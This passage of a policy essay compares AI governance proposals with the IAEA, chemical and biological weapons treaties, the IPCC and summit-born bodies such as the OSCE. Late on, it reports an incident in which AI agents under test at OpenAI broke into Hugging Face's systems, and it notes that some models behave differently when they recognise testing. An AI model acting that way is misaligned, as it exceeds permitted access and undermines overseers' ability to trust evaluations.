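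Their agreement became the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. The others promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The treaty also forbids its parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear states without safeguards, which gave those states a practical reason to accept inspections.

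The five recognised nuclear powers have no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspection, although they have opened some civil facilities voluntarily. This is probably the most important difference between the nuclear system and proposals for an AI agency. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not acquiring them, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, which already have the most advanced systems.

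Iraq exposed another gap. It was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings on the same site. They had checked Iraq's declarations correctly, but Iraq had not declared the programme.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied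 the protocol for two periods and stopped in 2021.

### The Board and the Security Council

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other security arrangements. The agency's Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 members to two-year terms, with attention to regional balance. No country has a veto on the Board. An AI agency could also reserve seats for leading AI countries, to give them some assurance against being outvoted by states with less at stake.

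Inspectors report through the director general to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's Statute also requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. The agency can withdraw its help and suspend a member's privileges, but it cannot impose trade sanctions or use force.

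Iran is the latest test of this arrangement. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to comply, but its resolution postponed reporting this to the Security Council (UK government, 2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to send the report, with 23 members in favour, Russia, China and Niger against, and eight abstaining (Al-Monitor, 2026). It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, and inspectors still had no access to key nuclear facilities (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026).

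Russia and China could not stop the Board, but each can veto action in the Security Council. In April 2026, at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi recalled that the Security Council had adopted resolutions on Iran by consensus until 2016 or 2017, and had also agreed on North Korea. He said that consensus "is gone" and expected the Security Council to decide case by case from now on. An AI agency that reported to the Security Council would have a worse problem, since the United States and China could each veto any measure against themselves.

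### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is, and every transfer in or out. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, weigh containers and measure samples. For each facility they work out the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

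Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900, ships 880 and has 115 left. That leaves 100 + 900 − 880 − 115 = 5 kilograms unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or it may never have existed. If the plant's measurements of what it received are wrong by 1 per cent, the error is 9 kilograms, more than the apparent loss.

The IAEA judges how much a discrepancy matters by comparing it with the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also sets *timeliness goals* for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. These are shorter for material that is closer to being usable in a bomb.

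| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Grossi said that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the war of June 2025 began. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kilograms each, which is close to Grossi's estimate of about a dozen warheads. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of such material within a month, but when the Board voted in September 2026, inspectors had been unable to enter key sites for about fifteen months.

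Because measurements are never exact, inspectors also monitor the material between visits. Seals on containers and doors show whether anyone has opened them. Moving spent fuel is slow, so cameras photograph storage ponds often enough to catch it. In the plant with 5 kilograms unaccounted for, unbroken seals and a complete set of pictures would make theft much less likely, though the accounts would still show the discrepancy.

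All this works because plutonium is hard to make, can be in only one place at a time, and gives off radiation. It also helps that the IAEA has kept the significant quantity at 8 kilograms for decades. The 1945 Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, modern designs can use less, and some specialists want a lower figure.

### What inspectors could count in AI

Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material. Nobody can copy one over the internet, and few companies can make the best ones. Belfield notes that each kind of dual-use nuclear equipment under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording each sale in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft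 and Meta.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. Some checks might not need a visit. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if a chip answers a coded message within 5 milliseconds, round trip, it must be less than 500 kilometres from the sender.

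The sampling calculation covers only chips in the registry. All six companies are American or Taiwanese, and China now makes its own AI chips. An unregistered chip factory would create the same problem as Iraq's secret enrichment programme, and dust samples could not reveal the factory, because chips are not radioactive.

Belfield forecast that a training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites and electricity records would reveal a data centre that large, but not what its computers were doing, because the same hall can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Hickey, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, concludes from a nuclear missile treaty that verification will need better ways to distinguish permitted AI systems from restricted ones.

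An agreement would most likely limit **training runs**. Belfield compares them with uranium enrichment, since both turn a scarce input into something much more dangerous through a long and expensive process. Developers would report large runs in advance, and auditors would receive anonymous records of how busy the chips were. Auditors could also send a small calculation to randomly chosen chips. If an answer came late, the chip might be busy with an undeclared run. This would keep the developer's methods secret, but it would not show whether a busy chip was doing permitted work.

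The limit itself would also have to change. When Belfield wrote, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations was a common threshold for extra scrutiny. A leading chip of the time could do perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. By a rough calculation, a run at the threshold would take 29,000 such chips about 100 days. If the computing needed for the same result fell as fast as training costs, about tenfold every two years, 2,900 chips would be enough after two years and 290 after four.

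An agency could keep the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and gradually stop detecting models it once considered dangerous, or lower the threshold and inspect many more places. Nuclear inspectors have never faced a choice like this. Hiding 29,000 chips would be a large operation, but 290 would fit in a modest computer room.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are the hardest to count. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because the closing stock falls, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts would still balance. Inspectors would also have less time to detect a theft, since a thief with enough computers could be running the model within hours.

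Inspectors could check how well a company protects its model weights instead of counting them. Using RAND's scale of five security levels, Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. But security checks don't help once a company has published its weights for anyone to download. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues found no direct nuclear parallel for publishing weights and thought it could undermine controls on hardware.

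Counting hardware could still be worth the effort. Hatz describes a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which concluded that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if verification focuses on chips and governments are willing to develop the methods early. This seems plausible for an agreement to notify others about the largest new training runs or to pause them, but much less plausible for an agreement to prevent certain actors from obtaining existing models.

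### Treaties with inspectors and without

The chemical and biological weapons treaties offer a comparison outside the nuclear field. Both ban a whole class of weapon and deal with materials with ordinary uses in industry and medicine, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and its Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states. As Wasil and colleagues describe, OPCW staff inspect chemical plants and have overseen the destruction of declared weapons. A member that suspects another of violating the convention can request a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice. The accused state may not refuse the inspection, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. This power is formally stronger than any the IAEA has, but no member requested a challenge inspection in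 the convention's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies on states to report on themselves and has a support unit of three staff. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a secret programme called Biopreparat that employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox. Other countries learned the programme's extent only after two scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

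Governments later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. To explain this, Wasil and colleagues say American officials worried that inspections could expose companies' secrets and argued that a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites. Inspections of AI companies would raise the same two concerns.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The comparison supports them, but less strongly than it seems to, since the biological convention may lack inspectors partly because biology is so hard to inspect. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a small tube. Model weights are more like the culture. If so, inspectors could be least effective on the part of the AI problem where negotiators most need them.

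Inspection does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. Inspectors did at least establish what had happened. Nobody did that for the Soviet biological weapons programme until people who had worked in it left and described it.

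Outsiders in an opposition group also exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Iraq's came to light after a war. The record suggests an AI agency would need protected ways for employees to report violations at least as much as it would need cameras.

Wasil and colleagues also studied the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. START had thorough inspections, but Russia halted them in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wassenaar decides everything by consensus and has no way to expel a member, so Russia has been able to block updates to the group's lists of controlled goods. Lists for AI would need frequent revision, so a consensus rule could be disastrous.

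Their other lessons are that agreements should reward members for joining, provide for enough experts to keep up with the technology, and accept some trade-off between openness and secrecy. These are sensible, but five cases are too few to show which features made a difference. The IAEA and the OPCW both have inspectors, reserved places for technically advanced states, and benefits for members, but the OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA, so the two are not quite independent evidence.

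### Three objections to an IAEA for AI

Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison and proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. Trager and colleagues propose certifying states instead. Belfield's agency would develop in stages from the AI safety institutes and the AI summits, adding data-centre inspections last. States that failed its checks could not import advanced chips, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports.

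**Governments do not agree about the risk.** After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argued that comparing AI with nuclear weapons as an existential threat was distorting the debate about regulation. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide evidence about the rest.

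In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for UN Secretary-General, called for the world to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. A-Baki told AFP that the United States and China had to reach an agreement, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). António Guterres was more cautious in the Security Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres asked for common methods to verify risks and for independent oversight. Guterres cited nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account.

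But the history suggests that both sides of this argument expect too much from agreement about danger. The danger of the bomb was well known in 1946, and the Baruch Plan still failed. The NPT succeeded because the superpowers both wanted fewer nuclear states. Tests can show that a model helps people make weapons, but they cannot give Washington and Beijing a common interest in being inspected. The objection therefore still holds if it is restated as a disagreement between governments about who should accept limits. Belfield's evidence has also weakened, because one of the regulations Belfield cited was an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

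**Vadim Kozyulin argues that inspectors cannot control AI because it is software.** In October 2026, Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because verifying a comprehensive ban was technically "practically impossible". Kozyulin said that developers keep advanced work secret, and that AI has a huge number of users, spreads quickly and fits into many other systems.

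Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible but points out that making one takes chips, buildings and electricity. This is a good answer for the largest new training runs but a poor one for models that already exist, and most of Kozyulin's points concern how people use AI after training. The answer also gets weaker as training methods improve. Belfield admits that the plan would be much less attractive if training became far more efficient or developers learned to spread it across many sites. Kozyulin's objection is decisive against a comprehensive ban, but a limited agreement on frontier AI could withstand it for some years.

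One objection is that the IAEA has failed, since North Korea left the NPT and in 2006 tested a bomb, and Iran's programme ended in war instead of a settlement. Belfield replies that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful at developing safeguards and detecting violations. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

That number is encouraging, but the IAEA is only partly responsible for it. American allies such as Germany and Japan had less need for their own bombs because the United States had promised to protect them, and other countries never had the money or the desire to build them. The agency has been better at checking declared material than at finding secret sites, and it has never controlled what happens after it reports a violation. Critics who call it a failure are mostly objecting to how the Security Council has responded to its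 reports. Belfield's AI agency would have the same problem, since it would also depend on other states to act. Belfield's alternative is to withhold chips, but like Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions, this would put little pressure on the United States or China.

Belfield expected that such an agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Such a group might work well among its members, but it would be closer to an export-control club than to the IAEA, which the Soviet Union helped to found.

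### What one historical case can prove

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where AI differs from nuclear technology. It gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing races and deterrence, cautionary examples of plans that failed, and a reminder that governments once seriously discussed putting a whole technology under international control. However, Hatz reviewed only works that analyse a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so the review cannot show how many researchers find the comparison convincing.

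The IAEA shows that rival powers can create an international inspectorate for a strategic technology. It also shows that a failed negotiation need not rule out a later agreement, since Eisenhower made his modest proposal only seven years after Baruch's ambitious one.

We can infer very little from one success about how likely the next one is. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe raise this problem in their history of the early nuclear years, along with possible biases in the surviving records. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Cuban missile crisis, or with private companies building the bombs, to see whether an agency would still have appeared. The IAEA also survived, so people looking for precedents notice it more easily than the schemes that governments abandoned.

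Even so, the slow development of nuclear safeguards is a warning for AI. It took 12 years from Hiroshima to create the agency, 25 to bring the NPT into force, and 52 to agree on the Additional Protocol. Plutonium stayed the same throughout, so the rules still fitted the material when they arrived. AI is changing quickly, so an agency that took 12 years to create would have to inspect technology that didn't exist when its founders began planning it.

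## The climate precedent: the IPCC and the two AI science panels

A body that only assesses research is easier to found than an inspectorate, because no state has to open its laboratories to inspectors or accept limits on its AI work. The usual model is the IPCC, the climate panel. Governments have already created two panels that do similar work on AI, so the IPCC is now most useful as a guide to what they can achieve.

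### How the IPCC works

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Its authors read the published work on climate change and set out what it supports, how strongly, and where researchers disagree. Each assessment follows roughly the same course:

1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected officers choose the authors.
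3. The authors write a draft, and other experts comment on it.
4. The authors revise the draft, and both experts and governments comment on the new version. The volume on physical science published in 2021 drew more than 78,000 comments over its reviews.
5. The authors write a short summary for policymakers. Government representatives then meet and approve it line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that the full report does not support.

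The whole process typically takes five to seven years, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School.

Line-by-line approval is probably the main reason governments take the summaries seriously, since a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it in later negotiations. But it also gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In 2014 governments cut several graphs of emissions by country income group from one summary, although the full report kept them. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

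### The 1990 report and the 1992 convention

The IPCC's First Assessment Report, published in 1990, stated with certainty that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and that this would warm the planet. It predicted that measurements would not show the extra warming beyond doubt for a decade or more. Without waiting for this evidence, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and more than 150 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

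The convention committed its parties to report their emissions and to aim for a safe level of greenhouse gases, but it set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for richer countries only, and the United States never ratified it. The world now emits over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

Emissions kept rising while successive IPCC reports made the science much firmer, so doubt about the science cannot be the main reason for the rise. Governments disagreed about who should cut emissions and who should pay for it, and an assessment of the evidence could not settle that.

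### Two panels for AI

The older of the two AI panels came out of the summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned a report on the science of advanced AI risks and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Two shorter updates came out that autumn. The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), in time for the New Delhi summit.

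According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to this second report and had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine nations, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Governments can comment through these advisers but do not approve the text.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, and the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40.

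Consensus ended in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly voted on appointing the panel's members. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine complained that the Russian member had links to a state-owned bank. The members, who include two Americans and two Chinese, serve until February 2029.

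The panel elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, effects and responses | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
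| Appointment | Elected officers choose authors after governments nominate them | UK chose the chair; governments and international bodies nominated advisers | General Assembly appointed 40 members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None | None |
| Pace | Five to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | One year, with briefs when the panel sees a need |
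| Main doubt about independence | Governments can weaken the summary | One government set the procedures | Unpublished interests and a few voluntary donors |

People were quick to call the UN panel an "IPCC for AI", as Chatham House noted in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). The name fits the panel's subject matter better than its design, which is closer to that of the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Governments comment on that committee's drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues, who describe the committee, thought this arrangement would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit.

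The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an alternative to the IPCC's way of approving reports. An advisory council would aim for consensus but could approve a report by a two-thirds majority, so no single country could block a sentence. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. The richer countries got their way, so the panel does not have to bargain with governments line by line, but no government has endorsed its conclusions.

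### What the panels have found about institutions

The Safety Report does not recommend policies (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025), and the UN panel's mandate does not allow it to be prescriptive. But some of their findings are directly relevant to whether the world needs another institution.

The International AI Safety Report and the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) both describe an *evidence dilemma*. Governments can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence that may come too late. The Panel cites the Safety Report for this idea and for the judgement that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Drug and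 aircraft makers, by contrast, face independent assessment.

The two bodies are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which relied on the report for several of its main points.

The UN panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and very little evidence about which of them work. Neither supporters nor opponents of a new institution can therefore use this record to show that stronger rules would succeed or that existing ones are enough.

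The panel was more definite about international forums. It described the AI summits, the standards bodies and the network of safety institutes as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and wanted a more sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. It called a UN platform "one promising option". This judgment deserves some caution because the panel, itself a UN body, is likely to favour UN options. It says openly that it starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for such risks.

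The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provided its strongest evidence for an institution in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026). The brief examines an incident earlier that year in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the panel's summary, failures like this can cross national borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel suggested in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The brief also reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could use.

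Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the panel's mandate, and the panel takes this to rule out some risks from chemical and biological weapons as well. These are among the dangers people cite most often when they call for an AI agency.

### The argument over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned how independent the panel really was. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that it named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests. They also objected that:

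- the report presents a broad consensus and does not show where the 40 members disagreed
- it warns about companies testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from those companies
- it gives no account of why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much attention, which happens to match the research interests of some prominent members
- the panel's secretariat belongs to a UN office with a policy agenda of its own

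Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this proved improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

Other evidence supports some of their concerns. Oweke reports that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Member states had also been unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which now coordinates it. The founding resolution contained no rules of procedure, so the panel has to write its own. In February the British representative asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. Tucker and colleagues asked for much the same thing five months later.

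The panel does not appear to have answered its critics directly. The UN's *FAQ*, which predates the criticism, states that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. In September, the panel repeated the points about the secretariat and UN review. The preliminary report adds that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance.

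These statements address fairly well the worry that governments or UN officials might edit the reports. They do much less to address worries about private interests, because readers cannot check disclosures that stay inside the UN. The IPCC also keeps its members' disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the AI panel could easily do the same.

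Other critics object to how the panel describes AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train the systems, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the September brief, arguing that the panel treated a company's careless conduct as a technical mystery about its models, when ordinary legal liability would have been reason enough to act.

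This is a little unfair to the panel, which called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson and did discuss liability. But the dispute shows that people can accept the same facts and still want different rules. Governments need better technical safeguards if the main problem is how companies train their models, but courts and insurers if it is how companies behave.

### Carnegie's case for two linked reports

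Pouget and colleagues had expected some of these difficulties in 2024, when the UN panel was still a proposal. They argued that no single body could do the whole job, because its aims conflict:

- a process that includes every country is slow
- a broad report can satisfy more governments but easily loses depth
- a report that uses only peer-reviewed research will miss the newest information, much of which belongs to companies

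They therefore wanted two reports. Governments and scientists would spend several years writing one together at the UN, following the IPCC's model and covering a wide range of AI issues. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. It would continue the Safety Report but with a permanent host, perhaps the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of AI safety institutes. The two groups could share advisers and hold joint events. The UN could formally request the annual report as material for its own, but neither report should have to wait for the other.

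Two reports now exist, though not in the form Pouget and colleagues recommended. Scientists write the UN's annual report without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the treatment of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement. The preliminary report covers risks at length, so the worry about dilution looks exaggerated so far. The worry about legitimacy looks sound, since the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, voted against appointing the panel.

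The Safety Report has its own weaknesses. Pouget and colleagues noted that the few dozen countries involved in the first edition were mostly rich, that the British government had set the procedures alone, and that Ireland's representative found the tone "excessively negative". The UN panel partly makes up for these weaknesses, since it has members from every region and a mandate to cover AI's benefits. That is a good reason to keep both the report and the panel, even though they overlap more than Pouget and colleagues intended.

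### Does shared science lead to shared rules?

Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, although it does not guarantee cooperation. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* goes further and says shared scientific foundations are what make durable action possible. Its example is the aviation agency ICAO, but governments founded ICAO in 1944 to agree on common rules for air travel, without first setting up a panel to assess the science of flight.

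Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Only a few companies made the chemicals responsible, and substitutes were within reach, so a deal was fairly cheap. For climate change, the science was strong but a deal was expensive. The cost of a deal seems to explain the different outcomes better than the state of the science does.

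Science can still change what governments think is in their interest. If a panel showed that badly tested AI mostly harms the country that builds it, the two states in the earlier example would have much less reason to choose lax rules. A report can do this only if the facts support it. If a lax state does gain a lasting lead, better evidence will make the race worse.

AI also changes much faster than the climate. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower pace, the tasks would become more than 1,000 times longer over a six-year IPCC cycle. The trend may not last that long, but a panel on the IPCC's timetable would be describing systems that nobody used any more.

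The two AI bodies have dealt with this reasonably well. The UN panel published its September brief about two months after the events it covered. But faster publication means less checking. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version".

Limited access to evidence is a harder problem than speed. Climate scientists can use public measurements from weather stations and satellites, but most records of how frontier models behave belong to the companies that built them. For the September brief, the panel relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed and on an investigation by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. If the companies had disclosed nothing, the panel would have had little to assess. Tests of AI models are also less reliable than climate measurements, because some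 models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently.

Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries, such as national AI safety institutes, that would collect companies' data and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Reporting requirements could oblige companies to take part, and legal protection could encourage them to be frank. Only governments can provide either, so here some shared rules will have to come before the shared science, which is the reverse of the usual order.

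### What a new institution could add

Governments do not need another institution to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate change. The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have done much the same work as the two existing AI science panels, and a third panel would compete with them for experts and money.

Governments could add most of what these bodies lack. The Safety Report needs a permanent host. The UN panel needs regular funding, since its secretariat admits it could not have done its work without its few donors. The panel could also publish its members' interests and negotiate a summary with governments every few years, as the IPCC does. Covering military AI would be harder, because the General Assembly would have to change the panel's mandate and the leading military powers would have to cooperate.

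The best remaining argument for a new institution is that companies hold some of the evidence privately. Neither panel can demand a company's records, and a national regulator sees only the incidents in its jurisdiction. An office that received reports of serious incidents from many countries could notice patterns that individual countries would miss. It would need a permanent staff, secure systems and an agreement on what companies must report, but it would not need inspectors or the power to restrict AI development. National safety institutes might do the same work by pooling their reports, if enough countries had an institute and were willing to share.

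## Summit series that did and did not become organisations

The AI summits have no permanent staff who could run an office for incident reports. Governments usually set up an organisation first, and its secretariat then arranges the summits, as with the yearly UN climate conferences. Velasco and colleagues call the opposite order, in which an organisation grows out of the summits, a "reverse" path. It requires little of governments at the start, but they may face harder negotiations later.

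All four series in the table began without a permanent staff, and three of them led to a standing institution.

| Series | First meeting | Trigger | Members | Years to a permanent staff | Legal form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) | 1973 | End of the Cold War | 35 states at first, 57 now | 17 | Political agreements, no treaty | Became the OSCE |
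| G7 | 1975 | Laundering of drug money | 7 in the G7, 16 in the new body at first | About 14, for the new body only | A paragraph in a summit declaration | Created the Financial Action Task Force |
| G20 leaders' summits | 2008 | Financial crisis | The G20 and some other financial centres | Less than 1, with an older forum's staff | A charter, and a Swiss association since 2013 | Created the Financial Stability Board |
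| Nuclear Security Summits | 2010 | Fear of nuclear terrorism | 52 countries in 2016 | Never | Voluntary pledges | Ended in 2016 and left the work to existing bodies |

### The conference that became the OSCE

The CSCE began in July 1973, when relations between the Soviet bloc and the West had improved a little. The 35 participants came from NATO, the Warsaw Pact and neutral countries, according to Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *The History of the OSCE*. After two years of talks their leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act, which set out ten principles for how states should treat each other and their own citizens. For the next 15 years the CSCE held meetings but had no organisation.

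That changed after the Cold War. According to the OSCE's *Paris Summit 1990*, 34 leaders agreed in November 1990 to hold a summit every two years and a ministers' meeting at least once a year. They also called for a secretariat, a conflict prevention centre and an office for free elections, which were based in Prague, Vienna and Warsaw respectively.

The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in January 1995. The leaders who chose the new name specified that it changed neither the members' commitments nor the status of the institutions (OSCE, 1995). The more important change had come in 1990, when the conference got a staff.

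The OSCE still has no founding treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so Russia was able to end the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine in 2022 by refusing to extend it.

Of the four cases, the CSCE is the most relevant to the rivalry between the United States and China, because both sides of the Cold War took part in it. It is not a very encouraging precedent, since the rivals talked for 17 years and created a staff only when the rivalry had faded. The IAEA shows that rivals can sometimes create a staff sooner, but mainly to control what other countries do.

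### How the FATF puts pressure on countries without a treaty

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. They asked it to study how criminals launder money, review what was already being done about it and set out what else governments should do, according to *Financial Action Task Force*, FATF's history of its first thirty years.

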